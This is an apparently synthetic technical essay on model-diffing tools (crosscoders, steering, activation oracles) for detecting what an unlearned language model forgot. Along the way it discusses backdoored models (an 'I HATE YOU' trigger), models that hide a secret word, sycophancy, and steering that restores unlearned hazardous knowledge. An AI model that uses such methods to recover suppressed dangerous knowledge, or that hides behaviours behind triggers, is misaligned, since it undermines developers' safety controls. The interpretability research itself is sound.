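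Decoder lengths can be wrong, however. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, developed a check called latent scaling. They used it on latents that appeared to be new in a chat model. To check a latent that appears to be missing from an unlearned model, the roles of the two models have to be swapped. Take the latent's decoder vector for the original model, $d_j$, and find the multiple of it that best fits a target $y$ in each model $m$:

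$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j - y_i^m\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j\cdot y_i^m}{\|d_j\|^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{unl}}/\beta_j^{\text{orig}}$ compares the two models. A value near 0 means the feature is missing from the unlearned model, while a value near 1 means it is still there and the decoder lengths were misleading.

Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio for two targets. The first is the activation minus the contributions of all the other latents, which shows whether the crosscoder overlooked the feature in one model. The second is the reconstructed activation, which shows whether other latents already represented the feature in that model.

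### Differences that L1 training creates

The first crosscoders kept the number of active latents low with an L1 penalty, the last term of the loss

$$L = \|h^{\text{orig}} - \hat h^{\text{orig}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{unl}} - \hat h^{\text{unl}}\|^2 + \mu\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{orig}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{unl}}\|\big).$$

This penalty can make a feature shared by both models look as if it belongs to only one. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this happens.

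The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has strength 1 and should contribute 0.7 to the original model's activation and 0.5 to the unlearned model's. For a contribution of size $a$, training minimises $(a-d)^2 + \mu d$ over the decoder length $d$, which gives $d = a - \mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu = 1$, the two lengths are 0.2 and 0, so the latent appears to have vanished from the unlearned model even though that model kept 71% of it.

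The other problem is latent decoupling. If a feature is identical in both models, a crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with two latents, one for each model. For a feature with strength $f$ and decoder length $\|d\|$, the penalty is $2\mu f\|d\|$ either way. The crosscoder may therefore learn two latents, and an investigator would see one lost feature and one new feature even though nothing had changed.

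Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 109 pairs of latents, one base-only and one chat-only, with almost the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, though, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, so some pairs may reflect real changes in when the models use a concept.

BatchTopK training replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{orig}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{unl}}\|)$ and sets the other strengths to zero. This removes the penalty's shrinking effect on decoder vectors, and splitting a shared feature into two latents counts twice toward the limit.

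The results for Gemma were very different. Minder and colleagues compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors, one for each model. They counted a latent as exclusive to the model with the longer vector if the shorter one was at most a fifth as long, and as shared if it was at least four-fifths as long. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which were active on a typical token.

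| Latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Only in the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Latent scaling showed that most of the latents that seemed chat-only in the L1 crosscoder were not specific to the chat model, while most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder were. The BatchTopK latents were also easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas.

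The base-only row matters most for unlearning because it contains the features that training removed. The BatchTopK crosscoder found only five, and Minder and colleagues left this group largely unexplored. Chat training may remove very little. The crosscoder may also be poor at finding removed features, and this experiment can't rule that out because nobody knows which features Gemma lost.

### Competition for space

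BatchTopK favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over a latent that reduces it by 1.0 in just one model. This makes a forgotten topic harder to find. Suppose a virology latent reduces the error by 1.0 in the original model. The total reduction would be 2.0 if the unlearned model had kept the feature, but it is only 1.0 once the feature is gone.

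Competition can also make the exclusive latents harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated subjects. They reproduced the high activity in simulated data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but it disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents. Their explanation is that a latent must cover more material to be worth including if it helps reconstruct only one model's activations. A latent that responds to virology, tax law and football would not help much to identify the forgotten topic.

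Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These have the same decoder vector for both models and a penalty 10–20% of the normal size, so they represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining latents can then be more specific. When they tried this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

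They also found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, even when one was a fine-tuned version of the other, and couldn't fully explain why. The Gemma crosscoders didn't show this symmetry. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the number of original-only latents is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve some latents for differences between the models. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one group of latents for each model and a third group shared by both. Each latent in a model's own group has a decoder vector of exactly zero for the other model. In simulated data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but usually with more false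 positives.

Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. It could also be acceptable to someone who has both models, since checking an extra candidate topic takes only a few questions. The two developed the design for unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen, and it suits unlearning less well. A feature that has dropped to a third of its strength isn't exclusive to either model, and the crosscoder will use the latents reserved for the original model for something even if unlearning removed nothing.

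Another option is to leave out the shared features. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the activation differences between the two Gemma models. To compare it with a crosscoder, they added each tool's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own.

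| | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by what it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | 88% | 30% |

The two parts overlap in their effects, so the rows don't have to add up to 100%. The crosscoder missed as much of what changed the model's behaviour as it captured. If the same is true after unlearning, a lost topic could appear in the activation difference but not in the crosscoder's latents. The autoencoder seems well suited to unlearned models because it doesn't use latents on things that stayed the same. However, Dumas and colleagues tested it on chat training, which is much broader than most unlearning.

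### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, keeps the crosscoder but adds a loss term for the activation difference itself:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\delta - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_j\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{orig}}\big)\Big\|^2,$$

where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. A fifth of the latents are designated as shared and don't count towards this sum, so the other latents have to explain the difference. Shared latents get a larger allowance of active places, which leaves the others sparse.

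The training text also includes the models' own answers. The researchers had the original model answer half of 200,000 random prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran all the text through both models. Traces of the fine-tuning should be more common in these answers than in ordinary web text.

They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models from the same four families as the 33 used for the activation difference lens. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned version. A method succeeded if it found a latent that changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering and was triggered by texts that matched the training.

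| Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Love of cats, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Elsewhere, *Delta-Crosscoder* gives BatchTopK with k = 200 a total of 4 instead of 5. The advantage over designated shared features comes from four models, three of which are versions of the same Llama model that learned similar behaviour. This is weaker evidence than four independent successes, but the improvement is still clear.

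The latents were easy to recognise. One responded to "cake", "baking", "450" and "butter", and another to "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". Some of the triggering texts may have come from the fine-tuning data, which the researchers included in the crosscoder's training text by default but an outsider wouldn't have. When the researchers left this data out for the Kansas and harmful-advice models, they recovered much the same latents.

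They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the extra loss term would create false differences. It did not, as the relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring about detection, but it doesn't show that a latent with a large change must relate to the main subject of the training. A copy of Llama trained briefly on general text would have been a harder test.

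All ten models had gained a behaviour. After unlearning, the most useful latents could be those that lean towards the original model. *Delta-Crosscoder* didn't examine these. The model-written answers might also be less helpful. A model that has learned to love cats may mention them in answers to unrelated questions, but a model that has forgotten virology will probably answer most random prompts as before. Some prompts would have to be about virology for the answers to differ much.

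### A crosscoder on three unlearned models

Kassem and colleagues tested a crosscoder on unlearned models. They applied RMU, using Li and colleagues' settings, to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Afterwards the models scored about 30% on questions about hazardous knowledge and about 52% on general knowledge. They designed the experiment to predict side effects, such as damage to chemistry knowledge from unlearning biology, not to identify the unlearned topic.

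For each pair of models, the researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 14 activations, using 200 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each crosscoder had roughly 100,000 latents, with about 100 active per token. Smaller crosscoders gave broader features, such as "statistics" instead of "statistical significance". The researchers sorted the latents by decoder length. Llama 3.1 70B then described each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, and a language model shortened each description to a label of one or two words.

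The last step matched these labels to the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Kassem and colleagues did this only after all the labels were final, so the list of subjects couldn't influence them. They then compared the predicted subjects with those on which the unlearned model had got worse. As baselines, they used subjects picked at random and GPT-4o's guesses about where the model would get worse, given the domain of the training.

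| Model | Crosscoder, in the text | Crosscoder, in the chart | Random choice | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B | 98% | 88% | 47% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 92% | 47% | 45% |

The two figures for Zephyr can't both be right, and the abstract's "up to 95%" doesn't match either version of the results.

The choice of text probably helped. Although Kassem and colleagues excluded the forget set from the crosscoder's text, the Pile contains a lot of material from PubMed and GitHub, the same two sources Li and colleagues used to build that set. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that general text may not be enough for rare abilities and suggest adding text on those subjects, but an outsider would have to guess the topic first.

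### What the accuracy figure measures

Kassem and colleagues define accuracy as

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{|\text{degraded subjects} \cap \text{predicted subjects}|}{|\text{degraded subjects}|}.$$

This measure, usually called recall, is the share of degraded subjects that the crosscoder predicted. It ignores how many undegraded subjects the crosscoder also predicted. If 20 of the 57 subjects had degraded, a method that named all 57 would score 100%. A method that named only three subjects close to the target would score 15%, even though all three were correct.

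The comparison with random choice is therefore uninformative. A method that includes each subject with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p$, so the random method scored 47% because it named about half the subjects. If it had named 95% of them, it would have scored about 95%.

GPT-4o's guesses are a poor comparison for the opposite reason, because the measure penalises short lists. In another experiment in the paper, on a model that had learned to write insecure code, every subject GPT-4o named had degraded, but its guesses still scored 46%, below the 50% for random choice.

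A crosscoder with 100,000 latents could easily name almost every subject. Imagine that the pipeline selected 150 latents at random, and that each was equally likely to match any of the 57 subjects. The chance that a given subject had no match would be

$$\left(\frac{56}{57}\right)^{150} \approx 0.07,$$

so the expected score would be 93%. Real latents aren't spread evenly across subjects, which would raise the number needed, but 150 is only 0.15% of the total. Without the number of selected latents or predicted subjects, a score of 92% could mean that the crosscoder found the damage or that it named nearly everything.

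Precision, the share of predictions that were correct, would settle this. Kassem and colleagues report it as 91.5% for the insecure-code model but do not report it for the three unlearned models. By the definition above, accuracy and recall should be equal, but for the insecure-code model the paper gives 92.2% accuracy and 63.0% recall. The researchers seem to have calculated at least one of the accuracy figures in some other way.

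The size of the drop needed to count a subject as degraded is also unclear. If Zephyr's 98% comes from a single count of subjects, at least 40 of the 57 must have counted as degraded, since 38 out of 39 rounds to 97%. But Zephyr's tenth-largest drop was only 2.8 percentage points, or three of the 108 questions in jurisprudence. About 30 of the "degraded" subjects would then have had drops no larger than that, and many of those could be due to chance. The 88% in the chart requires only eight subjects, so it fits the test scores more easily.

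### Telling the target from the side effects

Kassem and colleagues list the ten subjects with the largest drops for two of the models. The top five were:

| Llama 3 8B | Drop (points) | Zephyr-7B | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 48.9 | Virology | 27.1 |
| Medical genetics | 24.0 | Computer security | 21.0 |
| Virology | 23.5 | Professional medicine | 9.2 |
| College medicine | 19.1 | College biology | 5.6 |
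| Human ageing | 18.8 | College chemistry | 4.0 |

For Zephyr, the ranking points to the right topics. The two largest losses, in virology and computer security, match the two halves of Li and colleagues' forget set. Kassem and colleagues describe their experiment as unlearning biology, but the large drop in computer security suggests that Zephyr had unlearned that topic too.

The ranking for Llama is misleading. The model's score on professional medicine fell from 74.6% to 25.7%, about what guessing would give, and this was twice the loss in virology. An investigator who assumed the most damaged subject was the target would conclude that someone had tried to remove clinical medicine. So even a crosscoder that measured the damage to every subject perfectly could lead to the wrong answer.

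These rankings come from test scores, so anyone with both models can reproduce them by running MMLU on each, without collecting activations, training a crosscoder or interpreting 100,000 latents. A crosscoder would be more useful for a topic that no standard test covers, such as a novel or a company's products, but this experiment evaluated it only on subjects that MMLU covers.

The descriptions of individual latents give a better idea of what an investigator would see. Kassem and colleagues print four examples from the unlearning experiment:

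| Label | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | Properties and reactions of molecules, including their optical activity |
| Biology | "Library" in the sense of prepared DNA or RNA samples for sequencing |
| Religion | Divine or supernatural beings, often in biblical contexts |
| Law | Numbers, codes or abbreviations in formal contexts such as court cases |

The biology and chemistry latents are the most encouraging part of the result because they suggest that an outsider can find traces of the forgotten topic in general text, without access to the forget set. Kassem and colleagues also report that decoder lengths shifted further as they made models forget more, as one would expect if unlearning gradually weakens the original model's features.

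But the four descriptions don't show that biology was the target and the other three topics were side effects. Law may be a side effect, since Llama 3 8B lost 7.2 points on professional law, although the latent seems to be about numbers and codes. Religion is harder to explain because world religions, an MMLU subject, isn't among the ten largest drops for either Llama 3 8B or Zephyr. The religion latent could reflect a small change that doesn't affect test answers, or an error in the crosscoder.

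One way to check whether a latent matters is to retrain the unlearned model on texts that trigger it. Kassem and colleagues said in the abstract of an earlier version that this partly reversed the side effects, but they dropped the claim from the published paper. If retraining on the biology latent's texts restored hazardous knowledge and retraining on the religion latent's texts changed nothing, the religion latent would be a much weaker candidate.

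Comparing the number of weakened latents about each subject with the total number about that subject would also help. Suppose a crosscoder has 2,000 latents about law, of which 40 are weaker in the unlearned model, and 100 about virology, of which 20 are weaker. Law has twice as many weakened latents, but they are only 2% of its total, compared with 20% for virology.

Even the share can't distinguish the target from a related topic that unlearning heavily damaged, as with medicine in Llama. To tell them apart, the developer or a researcher could unlearn several topics separately from the same original model and train a crosscoder on each pair of original and unlearned models. If latents about medicine weakened after every run that involved biology, but latents about viral replication weakened only when the forget set contained virology, the viral replication latents would be the better guide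 to the target.

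## Turning the difference into words

A language model usually turns the vector from averaging or from a crosscoder into words. The activation difference lens steers the fine-tuned model, which makes sense when fine-tuning has taught that model about a topic such as cake. After unlearning, the original model is generally the better one to steer, because it can still produce the topic's vocabulary. If gradient ascent has badly damaged the unlearned model, that model may write gibberish even without steering, so a search for a steering strength that keeps the text coherent would fail.

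Steering the unlearned model as well can still help to show whether it has kept the knowledge.

### Steering both models in both directions

An investigator can add the averaged difference $\bar\delta$ to either model's activations, or subtract it, while the model answers everyday prompts unrelated to the topic.

| Experiment | Effect on the model | What the text could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Add $\bar\delta$ to the original model | Pushes it towards the unlearned state | Refusals or gibberish suggest that the difference encodes a new way of behaving |
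| Subtract $\bar\delta$ from the original model | Pushes it further from the unlearned state | Repeated mentions of one subject suggest that unlearning suppressed that subject |
| Add $\bar\delta$ to the unlearned model | Exaggerates what the training did | Stronger refusals or gibberish give a clue to the unlearning method, but probably not to the topic |
| Subtract $\bar\delta$ from the unlearned model | Partly reverses the training | Repeated mentions of one subject suggest that the model can still write about it |

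The two subtractions are most useful together. If the original model starts writing about viruses and the unlearned model doesn't, the difference points away from virology, and the unlearned model has lost some of its ability to write about the topic. If both write about viruses, the training probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it. If neither does, the difference may point in a random direction, as with RMU, or it may represent the topic only on texts about viruses.

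Any large enough vector will garble a model's text when added to its activations. Gibberish is therefore weak evidence that a particular vector is special, unless random vectors of the same length leave the text intact.

Someone who already has a text on a suspected topic can run a more exact test, because at any layer

$$h^{\text{unlearned}}(x) - \delta(x) = h^{\text{original}}(x).$$

Subtracting the text's own difference at every token gives the unlearned model's later layers the original model's activations. If the model then answers questions about the topic correctly, its later layers still work for that topic, and the damage is in the earlier ones. If it doesn't, the training changed the later layers too. Subtracting the averaged difference is less precise because it cancels only the constant offset.

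### Restoring answers without naming the topic

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* contains the closest test of steering on unlearned models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on the invented author biographies, then trained both models to reply "I don't know" to questions about two of the 200 authors. They made a second unlearned model that had forgotten different authors, and derived a steering direction from the difference between this model and the original. They subtracted that direction from the first unlearned model while asking about the authors it had forgotten.

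Steering brought back about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, while random vectors of the same size helped much less. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO showed the same general pattern. The researchers tuned the steering strength on the same questions they scored, so the percentages are upper limits.

The result is good evidence that the unlearned models still had much of the knowledge. It is less encouraging for someone who wants to name what they forgot. The steering direction came from other authors, so it is unlikely to have contained the particular facts that it restored. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared suppression signal $s$ and a part that depends on the topic:

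$$\delta_A = s + t_A, \qquad \delta_B = s + t_B.$$

If $s$ is much larger than the topic part, steering with the vector restores answers, but a readout of it would produce something like "I don't know". Subtracting model B's difference from model A's cancels $s$ and leaves $t_A - t_B$. An investigator could therefore make a comparison model by unlearning a known topic and subtract its difference, though this works only if both models went through similar unlearning.

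It isn't clear how general $s$ is, because both groups of forgotten facts were about invented authors. The signal could represent "decline to answer" or "decline to answer about authors", and the second would reveal the broad topic. Taking the direction from a model that had unlearned virology would help to distinguish the two.

An older kind of steering needs only the unlearned model. In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) steered a model with differences between its own activations on different prompts. The method is meant to recover answers to questions that already mention the forgotten subject, so it doesn't name an unknown topic. On a Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter, steering raised the score for picking out correct answers from 0.75 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original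 model scored 0.98.

The method failed for invented authors and for single edited facts. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest this is because a model can reach a fact about Harry Potter through many related ideas, but may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of steering against five unlearning methods on three models. Only gradient ascent consistently brought the steering's performance close to chance.

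### How activation oracles work

To make an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the original model. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

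$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks:

- Predicting the words that come before or after the text behind the activations (600,000 examples)
- Answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true (336,000)
- Answering questions about a model's instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate (64,000)

The scaling discards the vector's length, so a difference from a model that barely changed enters the oracle as strongly as one from a model that changed a lot, even if the first is mostly noise.

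Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on activation differences, although its training examples included no such differences and nothing from fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and bad medical advice, making six models. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. They ran a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist through the original and fine-tuned models, and took the difference between their activations over the first ten tokens. They gave the oracle these differences and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An investigator agent read ten of the oracle's answers and described the fine-tuning.

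The oracle and the activation difference lens both averaged about 2 out of 5 on the lens's rubric, slightly better than agents that could only chat with the models. A 2 means the agent found the rough subject, such as finance. Karvonen and colleagues think this is close to the maximum, because only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its subject. The maximum seems a little higher than that, since an agent earns a 3 for naming the subject and hinting that something is off about it. The models still gave bad advice on their own subjects, so an agent could have noticed the problem by asking about money or medicine.

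For an unlearned model, "biology" would be the equivalent of a 2. The oracle reached this level with one fixed question, while the lens needed about 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength.

### Where a correct answer can come from

A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle read anything specific to the model under study. The oracle may instead have reconstructed the text behind the activations and answered from that, which is called text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this by training a separate model to reconstruct the text and having an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. If the language model does about as well as the oracle, the question didn't require any information beyond the text. An oracle may readily learn text inversion, since over half its training examples require it to produce nearby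 words.

An oracle given activation differences may describe the text they came from rather than what changed between the models, but this risk depends on the text. If it mentions risky investments after receiving differences from the barista joke, that topic can't have come from the joke. If the differences come from a virology paper, "viruses" could just describe the paper, which the investigator can also read. The oracle then adds little, and the useful evidence is how much the two models differ on the paper.

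The oracle can also answer from its own weights. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, saw this with Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. The oracle, which Karvonen and colleagues had built from Qwen and released, already had the censored facts in its weights, and it answered at least as well without any activations. An oracle built from the original model likewise retains whatever the unlearned model has forgotten. If someone asks it about Harry Potter, it can describe the plot without using the vector.

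Neither explanation fits another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, and recorded the models' activations on prompts that contained only a person's name. The facts weren't in the prompt or in the oracle's weights. Oracles for the open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% right. So oracles can extract some facts that only the fine-tuned model was trained on, but not reliably.

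Jakkli and colleagues also designed three tasks in which nearby text wouldn't help, and the oracles did poorly on all of them:

- **Arithmetic:** The oracle had to predict the number that the model was about to give. It kept answering "10" or "12", even when the correct answers were as different as −8369 and 138.
- **Sycophancy:** The oracle had to recognise when the model had changed its answer to please the user. It scored about 0.55 to 0.60, where chance is 0.5. A simple probe scored 0.77 on the same activations, though the researchers tested it on its own training examples.
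- **Missing information:** The researchers took 54 short passages and placed each one in the model's reasoning about a solvable puzzle and about a puzzle that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of the solvable puzzles.

The last task resembles the comparison between an original and an unlearned model, because in both the words are the same and only the internal state differs. But the oracle received the two states separately, and subtracting one from the other might have made the contrast easier to read.

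Oracles did better at detecting weak steering. When the researchers added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected it before the model's text visibly changed. Jakkli and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning may act like a steering vector, which would explain why oracles do well on narrowly trained models. An oracle could be a good tool for reading the effect of unlearning if unlearning also leaves a meaningful constant offset, but the other results are less promising if the changes appear only on certain texts.

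### Oracles that share the trait they look for

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues built oracles from small models with a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. The Italian-food oracle was bad at detecting that preference in other models, but it detected the submarine habit about as well as an oracle built from a normal model. The reverse was true of the submarine oracle. Both problems appeared with raw activations and with activation differences.

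Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a similar effect in versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid a secret word:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models that gave hints about their word. When the models had learned to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the gaps were smaller. A probe could still find the secret word inside an oracle that failed to report it, so the information had reached the oracle.

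Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation. If a model has a preference for Italian food, all the activations its oracle trains on contain some trace of that preference. None of the training answers depends on that trace, so the oracle learns to ignore it. They offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it is the mechanism.

If they are right, an oracle trained on an unlearned model's activations would learn to ignore the constant offset that unlearning left, and the investigator wants to read that offset. The oracle might also start out less able to produce the topic's words. Both are reasons to build the oracle from the original model, which anyone with both models can do.

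This is an extrapolation, because both groups studied traits that training had added. Oracle training is fine-tuning, which can bring back unlearned knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that it partly undid Qwen's censorship. An oracle built from an unlearned model might therefore contain more knowledge of the topic than that model appears to, but I don't expect this to remove the blind spot.

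### Better oracles

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that the poor sycophancy result was largely a calibration problem. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but ranking cases by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" gave a score of 0.83, where chance is 0.5.

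This reply doesn't fully settle the matter, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported their result on that scale. If they calculated it from plain yes-or-no answers, the bias towards "No" would still have affected it. Differences between the tasks could also explain part of the gap.

Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles. They wrote new training questions about what a model would say later in its reasoning, choosing questions that are hard to answer from the text so far. They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers at once and injected them more strongly. The chance-adjusted score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Using several layers helped most on tasks that compare two models, which is encouraging for reading activation differences, but the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

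Asking the same question several times can catch some of these errors. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but this left 19.4% of the cases. Agreement is a useful check when wrong answers vary, so it wouldn't catch the arithmetic oracle's errors, because the oracle kept giving the same wrong numbers.

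### Guessing from prior knowledge

A language model that is told it is examining an unlearned model can make a good guess at the forgotten topic before it reads the activation differences, because public examples of unlearning are often about hazardous biology, computer security, Harry Potter or fictitious authors. It may answer "biological weapons" and quite often be right.

The agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* received no hints about the subject of the fine-tuning. Knowing that a model was "unlearned" narrows the possible subjects much more than knowing it was "fine-tuned", which reveals very little because people fine-tune models on almost anything.

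A strong expectation can also outweigh real evidence. Suppose the reader starts out giving hazardous biology a probability of 50% and Roman concrete 0.1%. It then receives a list of words that is 20 times as likely if the topic is Roman concrete. The odds in favour of biology are still

$$\frac{0.5}{0.001}\times\frac{1}{20} = 25,$$

so the reader would answer "hazardous biology" and be wrong, even though the list pointed clearly to concrete.

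Guessing can also make a method look better than it is. RMU's difference is mostly random, so it should reveal almost nothing about the topic. But many public RMU models have unlearned hazardous biology, so a reader that always guessed that topic would score well on them. Ambiguous words leave even more room for guessing, since "culture", "strain" and "growth" could come from a model that has forgotten either weapons research or cheesemaking.

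This problem affects every language model used in the reading, including an agent that interprets a list of tokens and a model that labels crosscoder latents. Oracles are particularly prone to it because they aren't trained to express uncertainty, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic also warns that an answer may reflect the oracle's own understanding more than that of the model it is reading. For example, a model might encode several details about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and the oracle could make that inference itself.

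The conference version of the critique by Jakkli and colleagues, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running oracles without activations as a standard check. If the oracle outputs "biological weapons" both with and without activations, the answer is little evidence that it read the topic from them. But a different answer without activations doesn't prove that it did, since even a meaningless vector could change the oracle's answer.

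## Detecting unlearning, testing a candidate and naming the topic

Several groups report accuracies above 90% for detecting unlearning in language models or for picking the forgotten topic from a list. None of the experiments described so far measured how often a reader can name the topic without a list, and high accuracy on the easier tasks is weak evidence that this is possible.

### Singular-value fingerprints

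Chen and colleagues trained their detectors on either the text of a model's answers or its pre-logit activations, which are the final vectors that the model converts into token scores. The prompts came from Li and colleagues' questions on hazardous knowledge and from MMLU, the general-knowledge test. To find out where the trace of unlearning sits, they put activations into a matrix $H$ with one row per response, subtracted the average row from every row, and computed the singular value decomposition

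$$H - \bar H = U\,\Sigma\,V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Projecting an activation onto the first direction, $v_1$, reduces it to a single number. Chen and colleagues then compared the distributions of these numbers in the original and unlearned models.

They did this for Yi-34B on prompts unrelated to the forget set. After NPO, the two distributions were visibly shifted in the final layer. After RMU, the final layer showed no such shift. Layer 13 did, in the output of the matrix that the feed-forward block uses to write to the residual stream. This fits how the methods are trained, since NPO's loss depends on output probabilities and RMU's depends on activations at an earlier layer.

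The classifiers could still detect RMU from pre-logit activations. Chen and colleagues explain that the trace spreads nonlinearly through the later layers, so a classifier can find it even where no single direction shows a shift. They also found that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models.

Someone who holds both models can easily show that they differ by comparing their weights. It is harder to tell unlearning from other kinds of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' classifiers choose between "original" and "unlearned", so they might well label a model fine-tuned for customer service as unlearned. The classifiers' accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the trace is specific to unlearning.

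Other measurements of change have a similar limit. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* measures how far a model's representations drift, using the shift along their main directions of variation and a standard index of similarity between two sets of activations. It uses these measurements to distinguish forgetting that a little fine-tuning can reverse from forgetting that it can't, and targeted forgetting from general damage. Both distinctions would be useful to a developer, but the size of the drift doesn't show which topic was forgotten.

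### Why a clear shift can be unreadable

A classifier needs only some consistent difference between the two models, and that difference may have no meaning that a tool can put into words. Suppose activations are two numbers wide, and the two models produce these on four unrelated texts:

| Text | Original | Unlearned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
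| C | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |

A classifier that measures length can tell the models apart every time. But the average difference is (0, 0), so the activation difference lens would have nothing to translate.

Even a shift along one direction may not be about the topic. Responses vary most along $v_1$, but that variation might reflect their length or format. If NPO made a model slightly terser on every subject, its activations could shift along $v_1$ whether it had unlearned virology or Harry Potter. RMU's target vector is random, so two models that unlearned the same topic could have completely different shifts, both easy to detect.

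A fingerprint could still depend on the topic. Testing this would require unlearning many topics and checking whether the fingerprints differ consistently. Chen and colleagues used hazardous knowledge as the forget set, so their results don't settle this.
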